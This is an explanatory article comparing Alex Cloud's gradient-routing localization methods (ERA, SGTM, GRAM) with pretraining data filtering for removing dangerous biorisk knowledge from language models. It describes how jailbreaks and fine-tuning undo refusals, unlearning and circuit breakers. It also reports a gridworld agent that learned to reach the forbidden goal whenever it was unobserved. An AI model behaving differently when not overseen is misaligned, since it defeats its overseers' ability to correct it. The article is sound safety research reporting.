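# Alex Cloud on localizing dangerous knowledge in a model versus filtering it out of the training data

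## What is data filtering, and why did Alex Cloud look for an alternative?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. During training, the network processes a very large collection of documents and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce the prediction error, which researchers call the loss. A model with low loss on medical text, for example, has learned much of what such text contains.

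Most of what a model knows comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of this process. A model pretrained on a broad range of web text learns dangerous knowledge along with useful knowledge. For example, the virology papers that help a student understand vaccines can also help someone make a virus spread more easily.

Developers usually address this after pretraining, by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training changes which questions the model answers but leaves the knowledge in its parameters. Users can often still extract it with the right prompt, called a "jailbreak", and anyone with a copy of the parameters can train the refusals away. Developers can also try to erase the knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. But *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which jailbreaks, rephrased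 questions or a little further training brought the "erased" knowledge back.

These failures have pushed researchers to step in earlier. With data filtering, the developer removes documents judged dangerous before training begins. With localization, the developer trains on those documents too, but stores the dangerous knowledge in a designated part of the network that can later be deleted. Alex Cloud, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, helped develop localization and has argued that it can work better than filtering when the developer misses some of the dangerous documents.

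Filtering and localization both divide the training data into forget data, the text whose knowledge the developer wants gone, and retain data, the text on which the model should still perform well. A successful method leaves the model with high loss on forget data (forget loss) and low loss on retain data (retain loss). Both methods need labels that assign each document to one of these sets, and at the scale of the web those labels contain errors, known as label noise. Some dangerous documents go unmarked, so the model trains on them like any others. Labels also mark some safe documents as dangerous, and filtering them out deprives the model of the knowledge they contain.

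### The case for filtering

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed public test of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the filtering. Their stand-in for dangerous knowledge was the material covered by WMDP-Bio, a public test written by subject experts. It includes topics such as dual-use virology and reverse genetics, which are close to bioweapons expertise but not harmful in themselves.

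The filter had two stages. The first was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers in the WMDP collection. It flagged any document containing at least two of them, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the strictest setup, the team removed all the flagged documents. In less strict setups, the second stage, a small text classifier trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, checked the flagged documents and returned those it classified as harmless to the training data. Every version added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

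The team tested the models in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt includes the question and four possible answers. In the "cloze" version, the prompt includes only the question, and the researchers check which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

| Filtering | Biorisk, cloze | Biorisk, multiple choice | General tests, average |
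|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 43.0% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 24.4% | 35.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, plus classifier for the last 50 billion tokens | 26.8% | 34.0% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist plus classifier throughout | 25.7% | 35.3% | 57.4% |

Filtering barely changed general ability. It brought biorisk knowledge down to near chance on the cloze test, but on the multiple-choice test these filtered models still scored nine or ten points above chance. The common summary that filtering reduced this knowledge to near chance is therefore too generous for the multiple-choice test. The team had already dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The remaining advantage over guessing could come from test-taking skill or from knowledge that slipped past the filter, and the scores do not distinguish between the two.

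Filtering did especially well against tampering. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can fine-tune it, which means training it further on whatever they like. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biorisk papers, drawn from the collection the test was based on. Scores rose for every model, as EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post acknowledges, but the filtered models still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered one. The experiment also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous topics. It failed after minor tampering, and even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid it. The team cautions that someone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run many thousands, so filtering's protection depends on good training material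 being hard to get.

Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance on these questions, but came close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract. A model with a search tool can get the knowledge in much the same way. Filtering also seems ill-suited to tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts, which come from a small subset of documents, but not for behavior that requires no precise knowledge.

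Anthropic reported a weaker effect in the same month, in work that Cloud did not co-author. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every pretraining document with a classifier, removed those above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. On questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. The team calls this a 33% reduction because the margin over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores did not drop significantly on any of the tests of harmless ability.

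One of the Anthropic team's side results is relevant to label noise. The team ranked several candidate classifiers on synthetic documents because it had no real labeled ones. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model working from written instructions. It was too expensive to run on everything, so the team tried it as a second check after a cheaper classifier. The combination slightly raised the trained model's score on the weapons questions instead of lowering it. The team suspects that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

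### How many documents does a filter get wrong?

A filter's precision is the share of the documents it flags that are dangerous, and its recall is the share of dangerous documents that it flags. Shilov and colleagues, who argue against relying on filtering, write that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* reaches only 44% precision at 98% recall.

Suppose a filter with those figures flags 1,000 documents. About 440 are dangerous and 560 are safe. The 440 are 98% of all the dangerous documents, so there were about 449 in total, and the filter missed about 9.

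In the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) report these numbers for the filter's first stage, a keyword blocklist, rather than for the classifier. The blocklist includes "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", and two such terms are enough to flag a document, so the low precision is unsurprising. The team added the text classifier to reduce these false alarms. Shilov and colleagues therefore quote the correct figures but attribute them to the wrong component, and their example describes a cruder filter that lacks the classifier.

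The figures also come from a test set in which about 36% of the documents were dangerous. The share is surely far lower in ordinary web text, and a filter's precision drops when its target is rare. The team also had a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judge roughly 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had caught, and it labeled about 8,500 (11%) as dangerous. If that rate is typical, nearly 890 of every 1,000 flagged web documents were safe.

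The recall figure is harder to generalize. All the web documents in the test set came from those the blocklist had already caught, so the test could not reveal any web page the blocklist had missed. The 98% describes recall on scientific papers and machine-made rewrites of them. The blocklist may miss web pages at a rate well above 9 in 449.

O'Brien and colleagues call better filters "a tractable engineering problem", and their results suggest that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can tolerate some harmful text getting past the filter. Using the classifier throughout returned many documents to the training data, but the cloze score rose by little more than a point. Still, EleutherAI thought after the project that filtering too little is a more common worry than filtering too much, because the models lost so little performance when harmless text was removed.

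Shilov and colleagues are less hopeful about better filters. They argue that good labels are expensive at scale and that dangerous passages often sit inside harmless documents. Some dangerous and useful abilities also depend on each other (entanglement), so a filter cannot cleanly separate them. They add that larger models learn more from each example, so a few missed documents could matter more over time. They cite Souly and colleagues, who found that even a small absolute amount of maliciously crafted data can influence a model's behavior. That finding is suggestive, but planting a behavior with documents built for the purpose differs from learning virology from a few stray pages.

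### Cloud's background and the record of his views

According to MATS's *Alex Cloud* profile, Cloud has a PhD in statistics from North Carolina State University and did applied research in reinforcement learning at Riot Games and Amazon before joining Anthropic, where he works on alignment science. At MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a research training program, he was first author of *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced his alternative to filtering. Gradient routing is a form of localization that controls which parts of the network each piece of data may update.

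Most of what Cloud has published on the subject is joint work. The 2024 paper has five authors, four of them listed as core contributors, and the team announced it on December 6, 2024 in a jointly written forum post of the same name, *Gradient Routing* (2024). Cloud's personal statements are in the comments under that post. In one reply he gives "my personal take" on the chances of finding a better version of the method, and adds that his colleagues think it less likely than he does. This is a reason not to treat the team's papers and his own opinions as interchangeable.

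In March 2025, Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler (2025) set out a research agenda in *Selective Modularity*, the closest thing to a statement of Cloud's wider program. They complain that current training produces "inscrutable, generalist models" and propose gradient routing as a way to give networks some deliberate internal structure, with uses in AI safety well beyond removing dangerous facts.

Other people led the later experiments. Igor Shilov, of the Anthropic Fellows Program, is first author of *Beyond Data Filtering*, from December 2025. Cloud is listed second only because the five middle authors appear in alphabetical order. The newest paper, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, appeared in July 2026. Its three lead authors work at the company AE Studio, and Cloud is the last of eleven authors. As a co-author, Cloud endorsed the findings of both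 papers, but their wording and emphasis should be attributed to the teams.

### Why not just filter?

An obvious objection to localization is that filtering is much simpler. To localize knowledge of virology in one part of a network, developers first have to identify which training text is about virology. If their labels are good enough for that, they could use them to delete the text instead.

Cloud and colleagues raise this objection in the introduction to the 2024 paper and concede much of it. They call filtering a "gold standard" for removing knowledge, and their experiments use a model trained only on retain data as the benchmark for other methods. They give developers no reason to prefer localization when the labels are complete and correct and the only goal is to keep knowledge out of a model.

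They write that comprehensive labels for harmful capabilities are hard to obtain and that existing filters rely on simple rules and blacklists. If a filter fails to flag a document, the model learns from it as usual. They argue that localization can still partly contain what the model learns from such documents because of an effect they call absorption, in which routing labeled examples to one part of the network also draws related learning from unlabeled examples into that part. If they are right, much of what the model learns from the 9 missed documents in the example above would be stored in a region that the developer later deletes.

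This also explains why the method has to run during training. A developer could instead train normally and look for the dangerous knowledge afterward, and one commenter on the forum post pressed the team to compare gradient routing with newer methods of that kind. The team replied with a "suspicion" that once training has strongly reinforced a capability, it is "too deeply ingrained" to remove later without damaging the rest of the model, but conceded that there was not yet enough evidence to settle the matter.

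## How does localization work, and why might it catch dangerous data that nobody labeled?

With gradient routing, the label on each piece of training text determines which parts of the network may learn from it.

A training step begins with a forward pass, in which text enters the network, each layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the last layer assigns a probability to every possible next token. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and the parameters stay fixed during this pass. In the backward pass, the training algorithm works back from the loss through the layers and computes a gradient for each parameter, which measures how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. An optimizer then uses these gradients to adjust the parameters.

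Gradient routing acts on the backward pass. It multiplies gradients by a mask that depends on the data: a weight of 1 lets a gradient through and a weight of 0 blocks it. Cloud and colleagues define this for any network that one can draw as a graph of computations. For a data point i, the routed gradient g at a node v is

gᵢ(v) = Σ αᵢ(v,u) · gᵢ(u) · ∂u/∂v

where the sum covers every node u that receives v's output, and αᵢ(v,u) is the weight the developer chose for that connection and that data point. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary training. In this basic form the forward pass does not change. The network still uses all its parts to predict a virology paper, but only the designated part learns from it. Once training ends, the developer deletes the designated part or sets its parameters to zero (ablation).

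### Three versions: ERA, SGTM and GRAM

Cloud and his co-authors have published three versions of the method for language models. All three work on transformers, the standard design for these models. Each transformer layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately using simple units called neurons.

Cloud and colleagues tested the 2024 version, ERA (Expand, Route, Ablate), on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland. They first added 64 neurons to the MLP block in each of the first five layers. During training they routed word by word. "Tree", which appears only in forget stories, got the strongest mask, "bird", which is more common in forget stories, got a weaker one, and "the" got none. The strongest mask gave the original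 neurons a weight of −0.75, so they learned to predict the word worse while the new neurons learned it normally. The team then deleted the new neurons and trained the model briefly on 64 stories from outside the forget set to repair the damage from the deletion.

The team worried that, because of the negative weight, the forget loss had risen only because the original neurons had learned to avoid certain words. They describe this as an "internal tug of war" between old and new neurons. Their preliminary measurements suggested otherwise. Compared with a model trained only on retain stories, the ERA model did better on the routed words and worse on the other words in forget stories.

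ERA masks the gradients of activations. Since the backward pass computes each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it, masking one also distorts what earlier layers learn. SGTM (Selective GradienT Masking), which Shilov and colleagues introduced, masks the gradients of parameters instead. It computes every gradient as usual, then zeroes those of the retain parameters just before the optimizer acts. This is less disruptive, and it also blocks updates from forget data that ERA allows. ERA leaves some layers unmasked, and even in the masked layers, forget data can update the weights that write a block's output back into the rest of the network.

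SGTM reserves a small share of every layer for forget data. In the team's first experiment, that share was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons. SGTM then treats three kinds of data differently.

| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Forget parameters learn? | Retain parameters learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled forget | Normal | Gradients of retain parameters set to zero | Yes | No |
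| Unlabeled | Normal | Normal | Yes | Yes |
| Labeled retain | Forget parameters set to zero | Normal | No | Yes |

The treatment of labeled retain data gives the rest of the network practice at working alone, so that ablation does less harm later.

GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules) has one removable part for each dangerous domain. Roland and colleagues attach several small MLP modules to every layer, alongside the ordinary MLP block. On a labeled virology batch, the virology module and the shared core of the network both run, and the module always learns from the batch. The core learns from only some of these batches (half in the main experiment on real text).

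Letting the core learn from labeled dangerous text is a deliberate compromise between removing that knowledge and preserving performance on other topics. In tests on a dataset of children's stories, the ablated model predicted the labeled topics as well as an ordinary model 69% of the way through its training when the core never learned from them. When the core always learned from them, that figure rose to 89%, but performance on the other topics also improved, from 90% to 97%.

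When a batch has no label, GRAM runs and updates the core and all the modules. The team's intuition, described in their blog post, is that the relevant module can then learn from the text even if nobody knows which one it is.

### Absorption

No mask restricts what the network learns from unlabeled text in any of these methods. Containing that knowledge depends on absorption. Cloud and colleagues propose that it works in three steps:

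1. Routing the labeled data to a region builds features there that are useful for a broader task than predicting the labeled data alone.
2. Those features take part when the network predicts related text that carries no label, and they reduce its prediction error.
3. Because the error is smaller, the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same features.

The arithmetic of training makes the last step plausible. In a standard language model, the gradient on the correct token's output score has a size of one minus the probability the model gave that token. For example, an unlabeled paper might contain the word "capsid", the protein shell of a virus. If the model gives the word a probability of 1%, the gradient has a size of 0.99. If the designated neurons have already learned enough virology to raise the probability to 90%, the gradient has a size of only 0.10. The backward pass computes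 all earlier gradients from these output errors, so the gradients throughout the network are much smaller too.

*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, an essay that Cloud commented on in draft but did not write, describes the designated region as "a path of least resistance". It goes too far in concluding that, if the region is large enough to hold the dangerous information, a model has no pressure to store it elsewhere as well. Prediction errors shrink but rarely vanish, and the remaining error still affects every part of the network. Absorption should also be weakest for a fact that appears only in unlabeled documents. The designated region cannot predict such a fact in advance, so the error is large at first and the rest of the network learns from it too.

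### The region has to take part

The second step of the argument requires the designated region to be running when the network reads an unlabeled document, because otherwise the region can't reduce the error on that document.

By contrast, DEMix, an older modular design, gives each layer separate MLP "experts" for different domains and runs only one at a time. Cloud and colleagues trained a DEMix model on their dataset of children's stories, with one expert for labeled forget stories and another for everything else, and then deleted the forget expert. If any forget stories were unlabeled, the deletion lowered forget loss. The remaining expert had seen far more text, including all the unlabeled forget stories, and the forget expert couldn't absorb any of that text because it was inactive during that training.

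For the same reason, *Selective Modularity* warns about gates, which turn a module's contribution up or down. If a gate is closed when the network trains on a harmful document, the rest of the network learns the document without the module. Gates are still attractive because a network that has sometimes run with a module turned down loses less performance when that module is removed.

SGTM has a version of this risk because it switches the forget parameters off for labeled retain data. If a dangerous document is mislabeled as retain data, the rest of the network has to learn it alone. The agenda already included a warning that training the ablated network this way needs care when labels are imperfect. Shilov and colleagues limit this risk by treating only a minority of the safe data as labeled retain data (25% in one experiment and 10% in another) and leaving the rest unlabeled. Absorption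 under SGTM can therefore help with documents that a classifier was unsure about or that a developer chose to leave unlabeled, but not with dangerous documents confidently mislabeled as safe.

### Evidence that related knowledge gathers in one place

The earliest evidence comes from an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model on educational web text. Whenever the next word was "California", they allowed the gradient through only one position in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. After training, they checked which tokens the model associated most closely with that position. "California" came first, and Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento were all in the top ten, although the team had routed none of them. Adding a single number at that position steered the model toward writing about California.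 The result shows that related concepts collect where the routing sends one of them, but they may also be present in the rest of the network, which would make removal incomplete.

A second experiment did test removal. The team trained a 700-million-parameter model and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA", "vaccine" and "cell", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons badly damaged the model overall, raising loss by 1.69 on virology papers and 1.94 on ordinary web text. The team then briefly trained the model on web text to repair it, and retrained it on two virology documents. Afterward, loss was still 0.182 above its original level on virology papers, compared with 0.032 on web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation barely changed the virology figure (0.171), so the increase in loss extended beyond those words.

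A commenter on the team's forum post objected that the two kinds of retraining were not comparable, because the web-text retraining had used 32 different examples while the virology retraining had repeated the same two examples ten times. Virology might have looked harder to relearn only because the model had less data to relearn it from. The team agreed and instead retrained the ablated model on its general training mix, which includes some virology, in 12 runs with different data. Web-text loss returned almost to its starting point, but virology loss stayed about 0.1 nats above its own, so the effect remained at roughly half its published size. A rise of 0.1 nats means the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability on average.

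To examine the learning signals directly, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter SGTM model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget data and every story correctly labeled. They then gave it new stories, treated them as unlabeled, switched off all masking, and measured how strongly each story would change each set of parameters relative to that set's size. Spanish stories would mainly change the forget parameters, and English stories the retain parameters. The forget parameters also responded far more to Spanish than to English.

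The retain parameters were less selective, with English text changing them only slightly more than Spanish text did. If only the size of the updates mattered, unlabeled Spanish text should teach the retain parameters a good deal, but the team's other tests suggest that it teaches them little. The team suspects that the direction of the updates also matters, and leaves that for future work.

They nevertheless write that their results "confirm" absorption. They measured a finished model that had been trained with perfect labels throughout, so the result describes where a well-localized network would learn next. It does not track absorption during training with missing labels. Roland and colleagues more cautiously offer absorption as the likely reason GRAM works despite missing labels, and list among their limitations that nobody has yet checked this directly. Their test also removed all the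 modules at once, so it cannot show whether knowledge from unlabeled virology data went into the virology module or was spread across several.

### How much leaks into the rest of the network?

The bilingual experiment also gives a number for how well absorption works. Shilov and colleagues call it leakage, and define it by comparison with ordinary training:

leakage = forget tokens that ordinary training needs to reach the same forget loss ÷ unlabeled forget tokens in the SGTM run

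To get the top figure, they trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. From the results, they learned how much Spanish text corresponds to any given loss on Spanish.

In one run, the team left 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled, about 144 million tokens. After ablation, the SGTM model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7% (965,000 divided by 144 million). If a filter missed the same stories, the model would train on them, so filtering's leakage is 100% by definition. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled.

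The team repeated the test with models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters, and larger models leaked less at every level of missing labels. They kept the designated region at one attention head and 64 neurons per layer, so its share of the neurons fell as the models grew. This is encouraging, but the largest model is less than a hundredth the size of the ones O'Brien and colleagues used to test filtering, and the larger models were also trained on more text.

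Two features of the setup probably make the result look better than it is. English and Spanish are much easier to tell apart than virology and the rest of biology. Also, ablation can push the probability of relevant tokens so low that the loss exaggerates how much the model has forgotten. The team adjusted the output scores to compensate for this in their main results, but not in the leakage test, where they wanted to simplify the comparison across model sizes. Actual leakage may therefore be somewhat higher.

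### Could earlier layers learn it anyway?

A commenter on the essay, posting as "the gears to ascension", doubted that knowledge would stay in the weights the developer designated for it. Gradients pass through those weights to earlier layers and adjust those layers to supply more useful inputs. The commenter expected this to "self-distill the insights into earlier layers", which remain after ablation. They put the chance at about 63% that the network as a whole would still learn the unwanted behavior to a significant degree.

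When SGTM trains on labeled forget data, gradients still flow back through the designated weights, but the mask cancels the updates to retain parameters in every layer. The one exception in the bilingual experiment was the embeddings, the table that converts tokens into numbers, which both languages could update because Spanish uses many tokens that English does not. ERA masks only some layers, so labeled forget data can still update retain parameters in the others. GRAM deliberately allows such updates whenever the core learns from a labeled dangerous batch.

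None of the three methods blocks the path for unlabeled data, so only measurement can show whether earlier layers learned usable Spanish from the unlabeled stories. The leakage figure includes everything the ablated network can still do with Spanish, however it learned it. If earlier layers had learned much from those stories, leakage would have been far above 0.7%.

The figure could miss knowledge that earlier layers still hold but the ablated network can no longer use. An attacker might reconnect it with a little fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues found a hint of this in a model trained on Wikipedia with biology as the forget data. At first, the model relearned biology faster than a filtered model with similar general performance, though the two later converged. They suggest that SGTM may have erased part of the knowledge only superficially. To address this, the commenter proposed a stop-gradient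 just behind the designated weights, which would keep learning signals from passing through them to earlier layers. Unlike parameter masking, it would also work on unlabeled text.

### What nobody knows yet about absorption

*Selective Modularity* states that "the dynamics of absorption are not well understood" and lists questions for researchers to answer:

- Do absorbing features reinforce themselves?
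- Does absorption work differently for a single word than for an abstract concept, or for one position in the residual stream than for a whole module?
- Can a region absorb features that seem different in kind from those already in it?
- How does the effect depend on the share of data with labels?
- How does it relate to the way a network generalizes?
- Does routing change the network's internal structure, or only select one of several equivalent arrangements?
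- Does the same training data lead to the same features being absorbed together every time?

The gradient measurements provide evidence about self-reinforcement, and the leakage curves about the effect of the share of labels, but only in small models. In both the bilingual and the GRAM experiments, the researchers also removed labels at random, so every unlabeled document had many labeled ones like it. A real classifier is more likely to miss whole types of document, such as those on a topic its training examples did not cover. The designated region may then have few features that could absorb them. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as a question for future research.

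## Does localization beat filtering when the labels are wrong?

Five experiments have compared gradient routing with filtering when some labels were missing or wrong. Cloud co-authored all the papers that report them.

### Stories about trees

Cloud and colleagues ran the first comparison in 2024, using ERA and the children's stories, where any story that mentioned a tree or forest counted as forget data. They hid a random share of the labels and treated the unlabeled forest stories as retain data. The filtering baseline was an ordinary model trained on everything except the labeled forest stories, so it learned from the unlabeled ones too. To check whether the knowledge was gone or just hidden, the team fine-tuned each model on 64 forest stories and recorded the lowest forget loss it reached. A higher loss means the model was harder to retrain.

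With 60% of the forest stories labeled, ERA's forget loss after this retraining was 1.53 and filtering's was 1.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.02. ERA did better than filtering at every level of labeling except 100%. The team plotted the other levels, including 50% and 25%, without printing the values.

The lead at 60% is small, since the ERA model gave the correct token only about 4% less probability on average. An ordinary model trained on all the stories had a forget loss of 1.47 before retraining, so neither method kept much of the targeted knowledge inaccessible once 40% of the labels were missing. With every label in place, ERA raised forget loss to 1.91 before retraining.

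ERA also damaged the rest of the model, raising retain loss with full labels to 1.67, compared with 1.59 for the ordinary model. One sample story about a kind girl named Lily includes the words "a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty". The team attributes some of the damage to the size of the forget set, about a fifth of the data, and found almost no damage when forget stories made up 5%. Still, the increase in retain loss was twice as large as ERA's lead over filtering at 60% labeling. Because the team did not match the models on retain loss, some of that lead may come from ERA's model being worse at stories in general.

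### An agent that can tell when it is watched

The 2024 paper makes a second argument for localization, about behavior instead of knowledge. The team trained a small agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent moved around a five-by-five grid with two goal squares, Diamond and Ghost, and an episode ended when it reached either one. The team wanted it to go to Diamond. However, the training algorithm received information about which square the agent had reached only when that square was under "oversight", and the agent could see in advance which squares were.

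An obvious approach is to give a reward of −1 for reaching Ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching a goal square in any other case. An agent trained this way learned to go to Ghost whenever Ghost was closer than Diamond and not under oversight. Similarly, if a teacher punishes only the cheating they notice, some students will stop cheating and others will learn to do it when the teacher isn't looking.

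The gradient-routed agent's reward did not depend on which square it reached. In episodes with oversight, the team routed the update to a Diamond module or a Ghost module, depending on where the agent went. In other episodes, the whole network learned as usual. The team then deleted the Ghost module and tested the agent on 100 grids where Ghost was closer and had no oversight. With only 4% oversight during training, the agent reached Diamond 70% of the time.

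Cloud and colleagues conclude that suppressing bad behavior is risky when labels are imperfect, because the model may learn to exploit gaps in the labels. Localization doesn't change the training objective. It uses the labels only to decide which part of the model learns from which data, so training doesn't reward the model for behaving differently when labels are missing.

This argument applies less directly to filtering. Deleting documents changes the objective, since the model no longer has to predict them, but it doesn't penalize the model for anything. The new objective still rewards learning virology from any document the filter missed. The gridworld's filtering baseline did not have this problem, because the team trained it on a random sample of episodes with full oversight. But it wasted data, and needed 20% of the episodes to match the routed agent at 4% oversight.

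The routed models' training objectives also changed somewhat. The gridworld agent had an extra loss term that pushed it to use the module matching the label, and ERA's negative mask weight trained the original neurons to predict some words worse. The team acknowledges that the gridworld lacks the complexity and asymmetries of real problems, and that an agent may not behave coherently after losing a module.

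### The exchange with Cleo Nardo

In September 2025, the AI safety writer Cleo Nardo posted a note arguing that gradient routing should handle imperfect labels better than filtering, and proposed an experiment to test this. Cloud commented that the 2024 paper had already discussed the hypothesis and provided evidence for it "in a toy setting", and pointed to the tree stories and the gridworld. He called the proposal "a great experiment" and said a couple of projects on similar questions were under way. Another reader thought the note's title made a working hypothesis sound like a demonstrated result.

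Nardo replaced the note with *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, which adds the paper's results. The new title is still worded much more confidently than Cloud's phrase "toy setting".

The essay also gives figures for the tree stories that do not fit the paper and are probably much too large. It gives increases in forget loss of about 0.5 for ERA and 0.3 for filtering with 50% of the labels, and about 0.25 and 0.15 with 25%. In the paper, ERA raised forget loss by only 0.44 even with all the labels and no retraining, and the two methods were 0.04 apart at 60% labeling.

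One reader replied that leading labs will choose whichever method reduces performance least, which favors filtering. For open-weight models, the reader thought that gradient routing with partial labels was still much worse than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The reader thought the main benefit of gradient routing is that developers can use it in many cases where thorough filtering is not feasible.

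### Spanish with 1% of the labels missing

Three months later, Shilov and colleagues published a comparison that accounted for general damage. They used the bilingual stories and the 64-million-parameter model, and left a random share of the Spanish unlabeled. The filtered model trained on all the English and the same unlabeled Spanish.

A model that is bad at everything will also have a high forget loss, so the team compared the two methods at checkpoints where they predicted English equally well. With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than filtering at any given English loss. By the end of training, it was almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained with a "perfect filter", which removes all the Spanish. SGTM is meant to produce a model that performs as if it had never seen the forget data. A perfect filter does this by definition, so the team did not aim to beat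 it.

The comparison covers only the range of English performance that both methods reached. The SGTM model finished training with about the same English loss as the filtered model had 80% of the way through. A developer who needs the filtered model's final performance would have to train the SGTM model longer, and the experiment does not show how the two would compare after that extra training.

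As the share of unlabeled Spanish rose, the filtered model's Spanish loss fell quickly and SGTM's fell slowly. SGTM had the higher Spanish loss at every error rate above zero.

The team also simulated classifiers that miss some Spanish stories and flag some English ones. Filtering discards the flagged English, while SGTM still trains its forget parameters on it. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did, except when the classifier caught all of it, and its lead was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80%. SGTM usually had a higher English loss, but the difference shrank as the classifier got worse.

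In this test, every story that SGTM treated as labeled retain data was in English. The test therefore didn't measure what happens when a Spanish story is mislabeled as safe, which is the error that absorption cannot correct.

### Biology on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues' second test used naturally occurring label errors. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Articles for which the classifier's top choice was biology made up 3.7% of the text. Many other articles, such as those on diseases, also contain some biology.

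The team compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones spent more of their training on the remaining topics.

The table expresses each model's final loss as the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach that loss. Lower is better for biology, and higher is better for the other two columns.

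| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM | 1% | 62% | 95% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept much more knowledge of neighboring subjects than the strict filter did. The weak filter kept even more, but when it and SGTM had equal loss on those subjects, SGTM had higher loss on biology. This is the strongest evidence that localization helps with a real classifier, since a cautious developer might use the strict filter when dangerous material is scattered through related documents.

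The differences in the biology column are less impressive than they look. Both filters had removed most of what the loss could measure. The team concedes that this might make filtering seem practical here, but expects larger models to learn more from what a filter misses. SGTM's 1% is also an extrapolation, because the smallest model the team used to convert loss into compute took about 2% of the largest model's compute.

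Retraining narrowed the gap further. The team fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it matched the ordinary model's biology loss. This took 350 steps for both SGTM and the strict filter, and 325 for the weak one. When the team started from filtered checkpoints that were no better than SGTM on general topics, the weakly filtered model took about as long as SGTM. SGTM's higher biology loss therefore gave little or no extra protection against someone willing to retrain the model.

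### GRAM with half the labels removed

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues studied topics closer to real dangerous knowledge. They trained 400-million-parameter models on web text, code and scientific papers, with small amounts of virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Text in the programming language Lisp stood in for specialized code. They then removed half of the labels.

The study compared GRAM with filtering and with LoRA, which freezes a finished model and trains small add-on matrices. LoRA started from a model trained on filtered data, and each dangerous domain had its own removable add-on. Both filtering and LoRA treated unlabeled text as ordinary text.

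After the team removed the modules, GRAM predicted the dangerous domains as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training. The figure was 85% for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 96% compared with 99%. Much of what a small model needs to predict a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that GRAM kept 60% of the dangerous knowledge.

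This is a much bigger lead than ERA had in 2024, and on more realistic data, but to make GRAM work with partial labels, the team had to shrink each module from 10% of the size of an ordinary MLP block to 1.25%. GRAM also trained on the labeled dangerous text at three or four times its natural frequency, compared with one or two times for LoRA. That extra training may have helped the modules absorb the unlabeled text. In their blog post, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues say that this result and another advantage over LoRA come from "two isolated experiments" and may not hold in general.

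### Better filters

In all the language-model tests above, filtering meant deleting whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, trying to keep out medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. In one version, they left the medical tokens in the input but did not train the model to predict them. This is like gradient routing with no designated region, since predicting those tokens updates no parameters. In the other version, they also replaced each medical token with a placeholder.

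For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did. At the largest model size, an ordinary model needed about 1/7,000 of the training compute to match the placeholder version on medical text, compared with about 1/30 to match the document-filtered version. The placeholder version also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

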